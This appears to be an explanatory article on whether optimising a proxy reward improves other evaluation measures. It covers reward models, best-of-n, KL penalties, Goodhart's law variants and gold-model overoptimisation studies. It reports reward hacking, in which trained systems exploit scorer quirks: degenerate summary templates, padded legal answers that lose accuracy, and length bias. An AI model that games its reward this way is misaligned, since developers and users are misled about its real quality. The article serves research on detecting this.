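# Do gains from optimising one proxy reward carry over to other evaluation measures, and how can this be checked?

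## What does it mean for a gain to carry over?

Developers often improve an AI system by training or selecting it to maximise a single score, called a proxy reward. The score stands in for the target, the quality they actually want, which would be slow or expensive to measure directly. The proxy reward nearly always rises during this process. Users, reviewers and the developers themselves then judge the system on other measures, which may or may not have improved too.

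An unoptimised measure is an evaluation score that was not used to train, select or tune the system. Carry-over is the change that optimising the proxy reward causes in an unoptimised measure. Improvements that have other causes, such as better data introduced in the same month, don't count as carry-over.

Suppose a newspaper wants a program that summarises its articles. The editors cannot read every draft, so the engineers use a model that scores each summary for "helpfulness" from 0 to 10, and they train the summariser until its average score rises from 6 to 8. The newspaper then checks three measures that the training did not use: the share of statements in each summary that the article supports, the summary's length, and its star rating from readers.

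The target is a summary that leaves a busy reader correctly informed. If the scorer gives longer summaries more credit, the summariser will learn to write longer ones. Readers may welcome the extra detail or tire of it. Accuracy may drop, since each added sentence is another chance to get something wrong, or it may improve if the scorer also marks down invented facts. The score's rise from 6 to 8 is compatible with any of these outcomes. The newspaper's other checks don't fully capture the target either, since readers can give five stars to a fluent summary that is wrong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to state what an independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as an oracle.

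### How developers push the score up

The helpfulness scorer in the example is a reward model, a model that has learned from human preferences or ratings to give outputs a score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts. People read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one; the published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model gives each summary a number r, and its training adjusts those numbers until the difference between them predicts the human choice:

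probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The OpenAI team set it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries.

A judge does a similar job, usually without special training on preferences. It is a general language model that developers prompt to grade an output, often against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria).

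Reinforcement learning uses a scorer of either kind to change the system. The summariser writes a summary, the scorer returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the summariser's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable. This repeats, often thousands of times. Best-of-n doesn't change the parameters. The summariser writes n summaries of the same article, the scorer rates them all, and the reader gets the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions. Just as the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth, the scorer has likely overrated the top-scoring summary, and the problem gets worse as n increases.

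Both methods move the system away from where it began, and KL divergence measures how far. If the original system gave output x the probability Q(x) and the optimised system gives it P(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all outputs x.

The value is zero when the two systems behave identically. Suppose the summariser used to write short and long summaries equally often and now writes long ones 90% of the time. Counting only this change in length, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.19 for n = 2 and 6.6 for n = 2,048. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the system near its starting point. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this penalty as the most popular form of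 control as of 2026.

Optimisation pressure means how hard developers push the proxy reward. They usually gauge it by KL divergence, training steps or the n in best-of-n sampling, which do not convert neatly into one another. Stiennon and colleagues found that people rated summaries from reinforcement learning and best-of-n about equally when the average reward was the same, although reinforcement learning had moved the system further in KL divergence.

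### Four outcomes for an unoptimised measure

Other measures can rise along with the proxy reward. The OpenAI labellers also rated summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, each on a seven-point scale. The system trained against the reward model scored higher than its supervised starting point on all three. Its summaries received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised starting point.

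A gain on the proxy can leave another measure unchanged. Wahi reports that revising a production system's prompt raised the share of its explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Another measure can fall while the proxy reward rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 320 held-out examples dropped by 43 percentage points. Training turned 141 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right. The answers also grew by 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. The decline began early. Between training steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a small set of 84 examples fell from 0.50 to 0.33, while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee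 safety. Wahi points out that a slight change can be enough when the original system was already close to exploiting the scorer.

**The target rises and then falls.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics as the proxy reward to train a model on medical questions, and tracked it with a gold model, a stronger scoring model that stands in for the target. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward kept rising to 72%. Overoptimisation is this later stage, when the proxy reward still rises but the target falls.

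Khalaf and colleagues also list, as a theoretical possibility, a true reward that first falls and then rises. A single comparison of values before and after optimisation cannot reveal this pattern or the opposite one. For example, a measure that rose and then fell back to its starting value would look unchanged.

Each outcome applies to one reward and one measure, so a single training run can produce several outcomes. The OpenAI summariser that improved on every human rating scored slightly lower than its supervised counterpart on ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference. Judging by the human ratings, ROUGE was the worse measure in this case, and the lower score was not a reason to reject the system.

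### How much a measure shares with the reward

A measure that was not optimised can reveal a false gain only where its errors differ from those of the proxy reward. The table orders the measures from those that share the most with the proxy reward to those that share the least.

| Measure | In the newspaper's case | What it shares with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The same scorer on new inputs | Helpfulness score on unseen articles | Everything except the articles |
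| Another output of the same scoring model | That model's "clarity" score | The model's parameters, and so many of its blind spots |
| A separately built scorer of the same quality | A second helpfulness scorer | The idea of helpfulness; often also the training data or the base model |
| A scorer of a different quality | An automatic accuracy check | Any feature, such as length, that moves both scores |
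| Human judgement | Readers' stars | Tastes that the scorer learned from people |
| Results in use | Whether readers later recall the story correctly | Little beyond the target |

Measures near the top are the most prone to metric interference, where an evaluation score is distorted because that score, or a related one, was used to shape the outputs.

A scorer can also be less independent of the optimised reward than it seems. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 reward models for each task and model size. They used one reward model to choose the best of n outputs and the others to score its choices. Reward models from other pretraining runs rated those choices significantly lower than the model that chose them did. Reward models from the same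 pretraining run overrated them, despite separate fine-tuning. The gap persisted in larger models.

Shared preference data has a similar effect. The same team evaluated its optimised systems with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and again with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse. A newspaper that commissions a second helpfulness scorer should therefore ask which base model it uses and whose ratings it was trained on.

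A scorer that measures a different quality has less in common with the training reward, but its results are harder to interpret because two good qualities can compete. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisers for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, whereas training for general summary quality roughly doubled their length. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether a fall in coverage under a factuality reward is an acceptable trade-off or a result of the system avoiding mistakes by saying very little.

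Human judgement is not fully independent either. The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues built was more biased towards long summaries than people were. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher about two-thirds of the time, while human evaluators preferred it about three-quarters of the time. But people also favoured longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which they preferred the system's summaries to the reference summaries by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Most of the gain therefore remained, but a small part of it came from a preference for length that the labellers and the reward model shared.

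### New inputs and new scorers

Two different failures can produce a high proxy reward, and they need different tests. One is overfitting to inputs, in which the system learns its training examples too closely. The newspaper's summariser might average 8 on the articles it trained on and 6.5 on this week's. Scoring new articles with the original scorer is enough to detect this.

Gains from learning the scorer's quirks can carry over to new articles. Suppose the helpfulness scorer adds a point whenever a summary ends with the words "key takeaway". The summariser can add that phrase to any summary, so its average on this week's articles will also be 8. Lambert makes the same distinction: an overfitted model does worse at the same task on new data, whereas an overoptimised model really has improved on the proxy, but the proxy was never quite right. Testing on new inputs therefore reveals only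 overfitting, and finding learned quirks requires a new scorer.

Real reward models have quirks of this sort. Stiennon and colleagues took reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, not advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three. The larger one mostly avoided that mistake, but it scored a post's title written twice above the title written once in about 42% of cases, against 15% for the smaller model. When the team optimised far too hard against an earlier reward model, the summaries converged on one strange template regardless of the post's topic. The summaries of a post about a broken fridge and a post about wanting to take up gymnastics both described someone who "stubbornly postponees" something, and both ended in a plea for help.

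Testing the scorer on new examples is not enough to show whether a gain will carry over. The 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* had almost the same accuracy on held-out human preferences; the largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet two of them from different pretraining runs would pick different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

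Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half and built a reward model from each half. They trained a system against one reward model and scored it with the other as it trained. According to Lambert, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the gap between the two scores may understate how much of the gain fails to carry over, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

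### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Writing about UK monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin restated the idea in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the number people aim at, which corresponds to the proxy reward. The psychologist Donald T. Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in 1976, using school test scores as an example. He argued that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort what it monitors.

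A developer cannot use either law to predict which measures will get worse, or after how much optimisation. Some flawed scorers do no harm. Wahi notes that a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so its top-scoring output is the best one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large scoring errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work to cases where the goal and the discrepancy are not independent. The newspaper's scorer would be such a case if it overrates length, because its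 errors and a summary's worth to a reader both depend on the summary's length.

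## When should a second measure be expected to rise?

A developer can forecast how a particular measure will respond as long as optimisation is light. The newspaper's engineers could score a sample of the original system's summaries, rating each for helpfulness and accuracy. If the more helpful summaries also tend to be more accurate, a little optimisation for helpfulness should raise accuracy too. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) derives a formula for the size of the gain and tests it on human ratings.

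### From a KL penalty to a reweighting

Suppose a developer wants a high average proxy reward r but pays a penalty for moving away from the original system Q. The developer looks for the distribution P that maximises

E_P[r] − (1/t) KL(P‖Q)

where E_P[r] is the average proxy reward under P. The number t sets the optimisation pressure, since a larger t means a smaller penalty. The best P multiplies the original probability of each output x by exp(t r(x)), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

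P_t(x) = Q(x) exp(t r(x)) / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ Q(x) exp(t r(x))

The proof takes two lines. For any candidate P, the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(P‖P_t) = KL(P‖Q) − t E_P[r] + log Z_t

and moving terms across gives

t E_P[r] − KL(P‖Q) = log Z_t − KL(P‖P_t)

The left side is t times the developer's objective. The right side is largest when KL(P‖P_t) is zero, which happens only when P equals P_t.

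This reweighting changes an output's probability based only on its proxy reward. If two summaries have the same helpfulness score, their relative odds stay the same, even if only one is accurate. Best-of-n also reweights outputs, but by rank. If an output scores higher than a fraction F of the original outputs and there are no ties, selection multiplies its probability by n F^(n−1).

### How much the second measure gains

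Let J be any other measure. As t increases, the average of J changes at a rate equal to the covariance of J and r under the current distribution. For small t, this is close to the covariance among the original outputs, so

change in J ≈ t Cov(J, r)

The KL divergence, d, grows at the rate t Var(r). For small t it is about σ_r² t²/2, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the proxy reward among the original outputs. Solving for t gives t ≈ √(2d)/σ_r, and substituting this into the previous line gives

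change in J ≈ A√d, where A = √2 Cov(J, r)/σ_r

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, one of which cancels here. The same result can be written as

change in J ≈ corr(J, r) × σ_J × √(2d)

At a divergence of d, the proxy reward gains √(2d) standard deviations, and a measure whose correlation with the proxy is 0.5 gains half as many of its own standard deviations. Suppose the accuracy of the newspaper's summaries has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with helpfulness. At d = 0.05, accuracy should rise by 0.5 × 10 × √0.1, or about 1.6 points. Quadrupling the divergence would only double that gain. If the correlation were negative, accuracy would fall from the start.

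Keeping one more term in each approximation gives a more accurate forecast:

change in J ≈ A√d + Bd

B = κ_Jrr/σ_r² − 2 Cov(J, r) κ_r/(3σ_r⁴)

Here κ_Jrr is the average of (J − mean J)(r − mean r)², and κ_r is the average of (r − mean r)³. The first part of B is positive when outputs with proxy rewards far from the average, in either direction, tend to be above average on J. The second part corrects for skew. When a few outputs have unusually high proxy rewards, the same t produces more divergence, so a measure that is positively correlated with the proxy gains less at a given d.

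When A is positive and B is negative, the gain begins to flatten. The formula leaves out terms that become important under strong optimisation, so this flattening does not show that J will later fall. Researchers rely on gold-model curves to study strong optimisation instead.

The d in these formulas is the divergence over whole outputs. For a measure that runs from 0 to 1, such as the share of correct answers, the average cannot change by more than √(d/2), which is 0.07 when d is 0.01. In the legal-reasoning experiment, accuracy fell by 0.17 while the logged KL divergence was below 0.01. Sampling noise may explain part of that fall, because the test set had only 84 examples. Training software also often logs the divergence per token, so the divergence over an answer of several hundred tokens can be much larger than the logged value.

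### A worked example with four answers

A system gives one of four answers to a question, each with 25% probability. The table shows each answer's scores and its probability after reweighting at three values of t.

| Answer | Proxy | Target | Third measure | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10.2% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16.7% | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 27.6% | 23.7% | 11.7% |
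| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 45.5% | 64.4% | 86.5% |

At t = 1, the weights exp(r) are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Dividing each by their sum, 31.19, gives the probabilities in the table. The mean proxy reward is 0.087 × 1 + 0.237 × 2 + 0.644 × 3 = 2.49. The mean target score is 0.087 × 1 + 0.237 × 2 + 0.644 × 1 = 1.20, and the mean of the third measure is 0.032 + 0.644 = 0.68.

The forecasts can be calculated from the original 25% probabilities alone. The proxy reward has a variance of 1.25 and no skew. Its covariance with the target is 0.5, and their correlation is 0.63. For the target, A = √2 × 0.5/√1.25 = 0.63 and B = −0.5/1.25 = −0.4. The third measure has zero covariance with the proxy, so A = 0, but B = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

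| t | KL divergence | Mean proxy | Mean target | Target forecast | Mean third measure | Third-measure forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 2.08 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.49 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 2.84 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

At first the target rises, because optimisation makes the worthless answer 1 less likely. It peaks at about 1.21 when t is 0.88. After that it falls, because most of the probability added to answer 4 comes from answer 3, which is better. With unlimited optimisation pressure, the system would always give answer 4, and the target would return to its starting value of 1.00. The two-term forecast is nearly right at t = 0.5 but does not predict the decline.

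A measure can rise under optimisation even if its initial correlation with the proxy is zero, as the third measure does. Answers 1 and 4 both score 1 on it, but they have the lowest and highest proxy scores, so their effects on the correlation cancel. Optimisation removes the answer with the lowest proxy score and keeps the one with the highest. If the third measure recorded something unwanted, such as a false citation, the increase could not have been predicted from the initial correlation.

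### Correlation across systems and within one system

Researchers often validate a metric by averaging each system's metric scores and human ratings, then checking whether the two averages rise together across systems. The formula for A instead uses the correlation across outputs that a single system might produce.

Helpfulness and accuracy can correlate positively across systems but negatively within one. Suppose the newspaper tests three summarisers and the more helpful ones are also more accurate. Within each summariser, though, the longer summaries might score higher for helpfulness and contain more errors. Training one of the summarisers for helpfulness would then lower its accuracy.

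The machine translation metric BLEU counts short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across individual segments. A metric may penalise bad output but be unable to tell average output from good, which is a serious weakness when the system being optimised already writes reasonably well. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, cites work from 2017 and 2020 that found similar differences between levels of analysis.

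A related problem is that pooling outputs from many prompts can inflate the correlation between two measures, because some prompts get better answers from every system. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all responses, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average from both lowered the correlation to 0.27. Choosing the response the judge graded highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

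Optimisation normally changes the responses but not the prompts, so the relevant correlation is the one within prompts. The spread within prompts also matters. In Landesberg's data, only 19% of the variance in the reference scores was between responses to the same prompt, so the standard deviation within prompts was about 44% of the overall figure. A first-order forecast from the pooled numbers would be about four times too high at the same KL divergence. Even 0.27 may not apply to training a single system, because the four responses came from three differently configured systems.

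The judge's weakness was partly due to its coarse scoring. It used only about 20 distinct scores, and two-thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. Asking it to compare two responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on 7,000 matched pairs, although 500 of these were easy control pairs that inflated the result.

### Why a correlation may not last

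Even the right correlation describes only the original outputs. In the four-answer example, the correlation between proxy and target falls from 0.63 to −0.10 at t = 1 and −0.68 at t = 2, although no answer's scores change. It falls because the system stops giving the poor answers that produced most of the positive correlation. Over the same range, the third measure's correlation with the proxy rises well above its starting value of zero.

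*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this breakdown. Under its definition, a reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the original system encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was for the original system. This is a stricter test than overoptimisation. At t = 2 in the example, the target has passed its peak but is still above its starting value, so the system is overoptimised but has not hacked the reward by this definition.

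They examined simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and a language model trained on human feedback. In all four settings, the proxy and true rewards were correlated at first, but reinforcement learning on the proxy alone broke the correlation and pushed the true reward below its starting level. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers, and average speed is the proxy for short commutes, which is reasonable for ordinary driving because higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Their definition allows the proxy and true reward to differ by any amount in situations the original system rarely encounters, and optimisation may lead the system into those situations.

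Laidlaw and his co-authors also proved that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty for departing from the original system's behaviour gives a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. The weaker the initial correlation, the larger the penalty has to be. A developer who knows the correlation is weak can still get a real gain, but only by keeping the system close to its original behaviour.

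### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. These ways often occur together, and each has different implications for a forecast based on correlation.

In the **regressional** case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for favourable noise. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an output that scores two points above the mean on the proxy will, on average, be one point above the mean on the goal. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it only shrinks the gain. The first-order formula already accounts for it, since a noisier proxy has a lower correlation with the goal. But very large scoring errors can make further optimisation harmful, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's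 result about the tail of the discrepancy shows.

In an **extremal** failure, high proxy values lie in a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In one form, the developer has fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line through a curve. The correlation of 0.63 in the four-answer example oversimplifies in this way, because the target rises with the proxy over the first three answers and then drops. In the other form, the process itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failures to interpolation and extremal failures to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. A sample of the original outputs may contain no examples from the region where the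 relationship fails.

In the **causal** case, someone intervenes on the system and changes the relationship between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two student tests whose scores are correlated. If a teacher teaches general test-taking skills, scores on both may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall, and more of the same training may achieve less. A teacher who alters the grades raises the proxy without affecting learning.

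*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) classifies a preference for long answers as a causal failure. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify this case as regressional or extremal failure if the system only selects among existing outputs, because their causal category requires an intervention. The distinction matters in practice because best-of-n only selects among answers the system has already written, whereas training changes how the system writes them.

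The **adversarial** case arises when another agent with its own goals responds to the proxy. If the newspaper paid reporters according to the helpfulness scores of their summaries, some would learn to write articles that produce high-scoring summaries. A correlation measured before the reporters knew about the scheme would be weak evidence of how they behaved afterwards. This case includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that its experiments are unlikely to capture adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically, and that its results might not hold for more capable models.

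### Testing the forecast

Choi and colleagues tested the A√d + Bd formula on three sets of outputs that several people had already rated. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, which eight raters scored on four qualities. The WMT data are translations in which annotators marked errors, and OpenMEVA consists of computer-generated stories. For each set, the researchers used one person's ratings as the proxy reward and the average of the other raters' scores as the target. In a fourth test, they used the language model GPT-4o as the proxy for the human ratings of the SummEval summaries.

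For each proxy-target pair, the researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the items and forecast the gain from reweighting the other 70%. They repeated this with 50 random splits. The table gives the average absolute error at d = 0.10, in the units of each dataset's human scores. The "reliability only" forecast uses the variances of the proxy and the human scores, but not whether the two agree on which items are good.

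| Test | Actual mean gain | Error, A√d + Bd | Error, A√d only | Error, reliability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| GPT-4o as proxy | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| WMT translation | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| OpenMEVA stories | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The full forecast missed the actual gain by 4% to 17%. Most of its accuracy came from A, and B added a correction that helped more as d increased. On the stories, B made little difference. When the researchers shuffled the proxy scores among the items, the actual gain and A both fell to about zero on average, while the reliability-only forecast still predicted a large gain. Consistent ratings are therefore not evidence that a second measure will rise.

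More flexible statistical methods, fitted to the same 30% of items, were about as accurate. The advantage of A and B is that a developer can calculate them from a few hundred rated outputs and use them to plan a study before any optimisation.

This was a favourable test because the researchers reweighted existing items in exactly the way the derivation assumes. The errors therefore reflect small samples and the missing higher-order terms, not the behaviour of a real training algorithm. The rated and held-out items could also share prompts and source systems. Most importantly, the main tests pooled items across prompts, which mixes in the differences between prompts that Landesberg found misleading.

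The checked range is also narrow. It ends at d = 0.10, where the proxy reward has risen by about 0.45 of its standard deviation. Even best-of-2, at about d = 0.19, normally exceeds this limit. Only four of the 2,101 best-of-n cases that Choi and colleagues examined, with n from 2 to 64, fell within the range. In those four, at least 85% of the items were tied for the top proxy score, which limits how much divergence selection can produce.

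In one experiment, the team trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model wrote eight answers to each of about 1,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst of each eight. The team then used direct preference optimisation to train the language model to prefer the best answer to the worst. A different reward model, not used in training, supplied the target scores. The team estimated A and B separately for each of 99 other prompts, which avoids the pooling problem, and measured the gain on another 200.

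At an average divergence of 0.04, the target rose by 0.021, roughly half the gain of about 0.038 that the formula had forecast. Ideal reweighting at the same divergence would have raised it by 0.042. A likely reason for the shortfall is that training also changed the model in ways unrelated to the proxy reward, which increased the divergence without raising the target.

The target in this experiment was a second reward model's score, not a human rating. The team estimated the gain by reweighting 32 existing answers per prompt according to how much more likely training had made each one. The result supports the predicted direction of change for gentle training, but A√d + Bd is better read as an optimistic estimate of the size of that change.

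## What happens as the reward is pushed harder?

A forecast from the original outputs covers only light optimisation. To study stronger optimisation, researchers have to score the target at many points during optimisation and for many proxies. This would take more human ratings than they can usually afford, so they often use a gold model instead.

### The gold-model experiment

The experiment has four steps:

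1. A large reward model, the gold model, scores pairs of responses, and the researchers label the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred.
2. They train smaller reward models on these labels. Each one is a proxy for the gold model.
3. They optimise a language model against one proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n.
4. At each level of optimisation pressure, they record both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

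The gold model is deliberately much larger than its proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and that using a much larger gold model reproduces this problem.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced the design in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team kept 10% of them for testing. They measured gold scores in standard deviations from the original system's average. As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

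### The shape of the curve

The OpenAI team measured distance from the original system as d = √KL, so d here is the square root of the quantity called d in the previous section. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula for the gold score cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

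Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n, the gold score then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, where it is one standard deviation higher than at the start. This takes about 150 samples per prompt. The gain disappears at d = 4, but that would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

The best-of-n formula has the same form as the small-divergence forecast, but its coefficients come from fitting the whole curve rather than from the original outputs. The team chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results of a new experiment up to n = 60,000 well.

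Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Optimising a system with 6 billion parameters gained less than optimising one with 1.2 billion, because the larger system started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

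Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that its size did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting system. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, in that it only limited how far the system moved. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, a developer who uses a penalty still has to find out how far the system can move before the gold score starts to fall.

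Retraining the reward model on fresh labels may help more. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning formula implies an extra gain of βd log k. The team did not test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for direct preference optimisation at higher KL divergence.

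The fall is common but not inevitable. Regressional error with normally distributed noise only slows the rise, so a fall suggests another cause, such as an extremal failure. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same base model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each in turn as the gold model for the others. Best-of-n hardly lowered the gold score when the gold model had been trained on unaltered labels, but lowered it for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels had been reversed.

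### How preference data limits the gain

The OpenAI team found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

Their mathematical model treats the gold rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of these responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain over the original system then satisfies

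gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K follows from the identity used earlier to derive the reweighting. With the gold reward in place of the proxy, the identity gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For comparison, choosing the best of n responses produces a KL divergence of about log n, and the best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The limit for a KL divergence of K is therefore roughly the gain from a perfect choice among e^K candidates.

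The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt at hand. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average result. The system can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2pM.

A developer can get close to this ceiling by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which uses all M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. This covers far fewer responses, but taking the square root only halves the logarithm, so the gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling when both budgets are large. Aouad and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds when the labels are noisy.

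The practical advice is to let K grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies raising K by about 0.7. Gains grow slowly with more data, since √log M is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. The formula gives the best possible gain, but not how far the gold score falls if a developer optimises past that point.

To test the rule, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to score 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reached at any level of selection, and fitted four curves to those peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains. "Reweighting" applies the exponential weights derived earlier to the existing responses.

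| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Logarithmic growth clearly fits the results better than growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because log M fits almost as well and, for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, slightly better. With exact labels, √(log M) fits the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin.

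The team added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment does not show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. The team only selected and reweighted existing responses, without using human preferences or training any systems. It also needed the gold scores to locate each peak, and a developer working with real users would not have those scores.

### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the result?

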